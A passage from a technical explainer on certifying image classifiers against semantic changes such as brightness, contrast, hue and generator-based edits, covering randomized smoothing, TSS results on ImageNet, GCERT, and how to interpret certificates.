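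Hue shifts avoid the problem because two in a row always equal one shift by their sum, and neither pushes a channel out of range, since each pixel keeps its largest and smallest values. The formula for brightness therefore also applies to hue, apart from small rounding errors. With a standard deviation of 60 degrees and the same vote shares as before, the certified range would be 77 degrees in either direction.

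The guarantee can even cover the whole hue wheel. If the vote draws its shifts evenly from all hues, an attacker's shift doesn't change that distribution, so the vote shares stay the same. However, the classifier can then no longer use hue to tell classes apart. These are consequences of the mathematics and not measured results, since Fischer and colleagues tested rotation and translation, and TSS leaves hue out. Saturation has the same problem as brightness because its values stop at 0 and 1.

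### Results on ImageNet

Nobody can calculate the vote shares exactly, so the program estimates them from a sample. For brightness and contrast, Li and colleagues used 100,000 votes per picture and a lower confidence limit that exceeds the true share at most 0.1% of the time. If 90,000 of the votes go to one label, the certified range with $\sigma=0.3$ is 0.380, slightly less than the 0.384 it would be if the true share were known to be 0.9. With 90 votes out of 100, the range would be only about 0.23.

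The table gives accuracy in percent on 500 ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network scored 74.4% on the unaltered ones.

| Permitted change | Ordinary network, attacked | Voting classifier, attacked | Voting classifier, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 18.4 | 70.4 | 70.0 |
| Contrast and brightness, ±40% each | 0.0 | 68.4 | 61.4 |
| Contrast and brightness, ±20% each, with blur and movement | 4.0 | 47.4 | 32.8 |
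| Rotation, ±30 degrees | 37.0 | 37.8 | 30.4 |

For brightness, the classifier's accuracy under attack is almost the same as the accuracy the proof guarantees. The defence also lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs only slightly, since the voting classifier got 72.2% of them right. For contrast and brightness together, the true worst-case accuracy is between 61.4% and 68.4%. With 500 photographs, each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points.

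The ordinary network's collapse makes voting look more effective than it is, because Li and colleagues also trained the voting classifier's base network on randomly changed pictures. Attacking that base network without the vote would show how much of the protection comes from the training alone.

### GCERT: certifying a generator's edits

Smoothing in this form needs changes with a simple formula. *GSmooth* (2022) makes the same criticism of earlier smoothing methods, and fog or a different hairstyle has no such formula at all. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, take these changes from a generative model instead. Their system, GCERT, represents a picture as a point $z$ in the generator's latent space and an edit as a direction $v$. The pictures to certify are then

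$$G(z+tv),\qquad 0\le t\le t_{\max},$$

where $t$ is the strength of the edit. For this to work, moving along $v$ has to change one property without disturbing the others, and the picture has to change smoothly as $t$ grows. Yuan and colleagues adjust the latent space to meet both conditions. Their edits include weather, artistic style and opening or closing a person's eyes.

Because the set is a straight line segment, the check can be exact. If the generator and the classifier consist of ReLUs and linear layers, the right label's lead is piecewise linear in $t$. Its lowest value is at a bend or at one end, so a program that finds every bend has only finitely many points to check. This check is sound (it never certifies a model that fails) and complete (it certifies every model that doesn't fail). Semantify-NN is sound but not complete, which may account for part of its 29-degree gap. The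 output of its hue layer is also piecewise linear, so the exact check should work there too, at least on networks small enough to keep the number of bends manageable.

Yuan and colleagues consider a probabilistic guarantee less desirable where security is critical, but their own guarantee covers only pictures that the generator can make. A real photograph of the same street in fog is almost certainly not on the segment, and even the starting point $G(z)$ is a reconstruction of the original photograph. As with attribute generators, an edit may change whose face is shown. GCERT could then prove that a face-recognition model keeps giving the first person's name, even though that name is now wrong.

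### How to read a certificate

A proven range of contrast and brightness changes needs units and an exact formula. In their results, Li and colleagues add the brightness change $b$ after applying the contrast change $c$, as $(1+c)x+b$, but their proof adds it before scaling, as $e^k(x+b)$. With the contrast reduced by 40%, adding 0.4 afterwards equals adding 0.67 beforehand. A tester should therefore check which rectangle of parameter values the code covered and whether it allowed for clipping.

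A wide certified range is also weak evidence of robustness to changes outside it. One of Li and colleagues' models had a certified accuracy of 32.8% for blur, movement, brightness and contrast together. It scored 21.9% on the most severe level of ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with corruptions such as fog and snow. A network trained with AugMix, a method that mixes several random alterations of each picture, scored higher on the same test, at 25.7%, although its certified accuracy was zero.

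A certificate applies only to the model that was certified. A smoothing certificate covers the voting classifier at a particular noise level, so deploying only the base network to save time loses the guarantee. A GCERT result depends on the generator as well as the classifier.

The 0.1% in a smoothing certificate is the chance that the sample of votes was misleading for a given picture, not the share of brightness settings that fool the model. Across 10,000 certified pictures, a tester should expect at most about ten certificates to lack a valid proof, and the model may still be right on those pictures.

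Computing time limits how many pictures a tester can certify. TSS usually needed between 200 and 2,000 seconds for an ImageNet picture on one graphics processor from 2018, so 1,000 pictures would have taken between 2 and 23 days. Newer hardware shortens this, and sampling methods scale to larger models because they only need to run the model. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) applied a sampling method to large pretrained segmentation networks and found that the running time depended mainly on how long the network takes to process a picture. The paper covered pixel changes rather than hue, so it doesn't extend Semantify-NN's hue results to larger networks.
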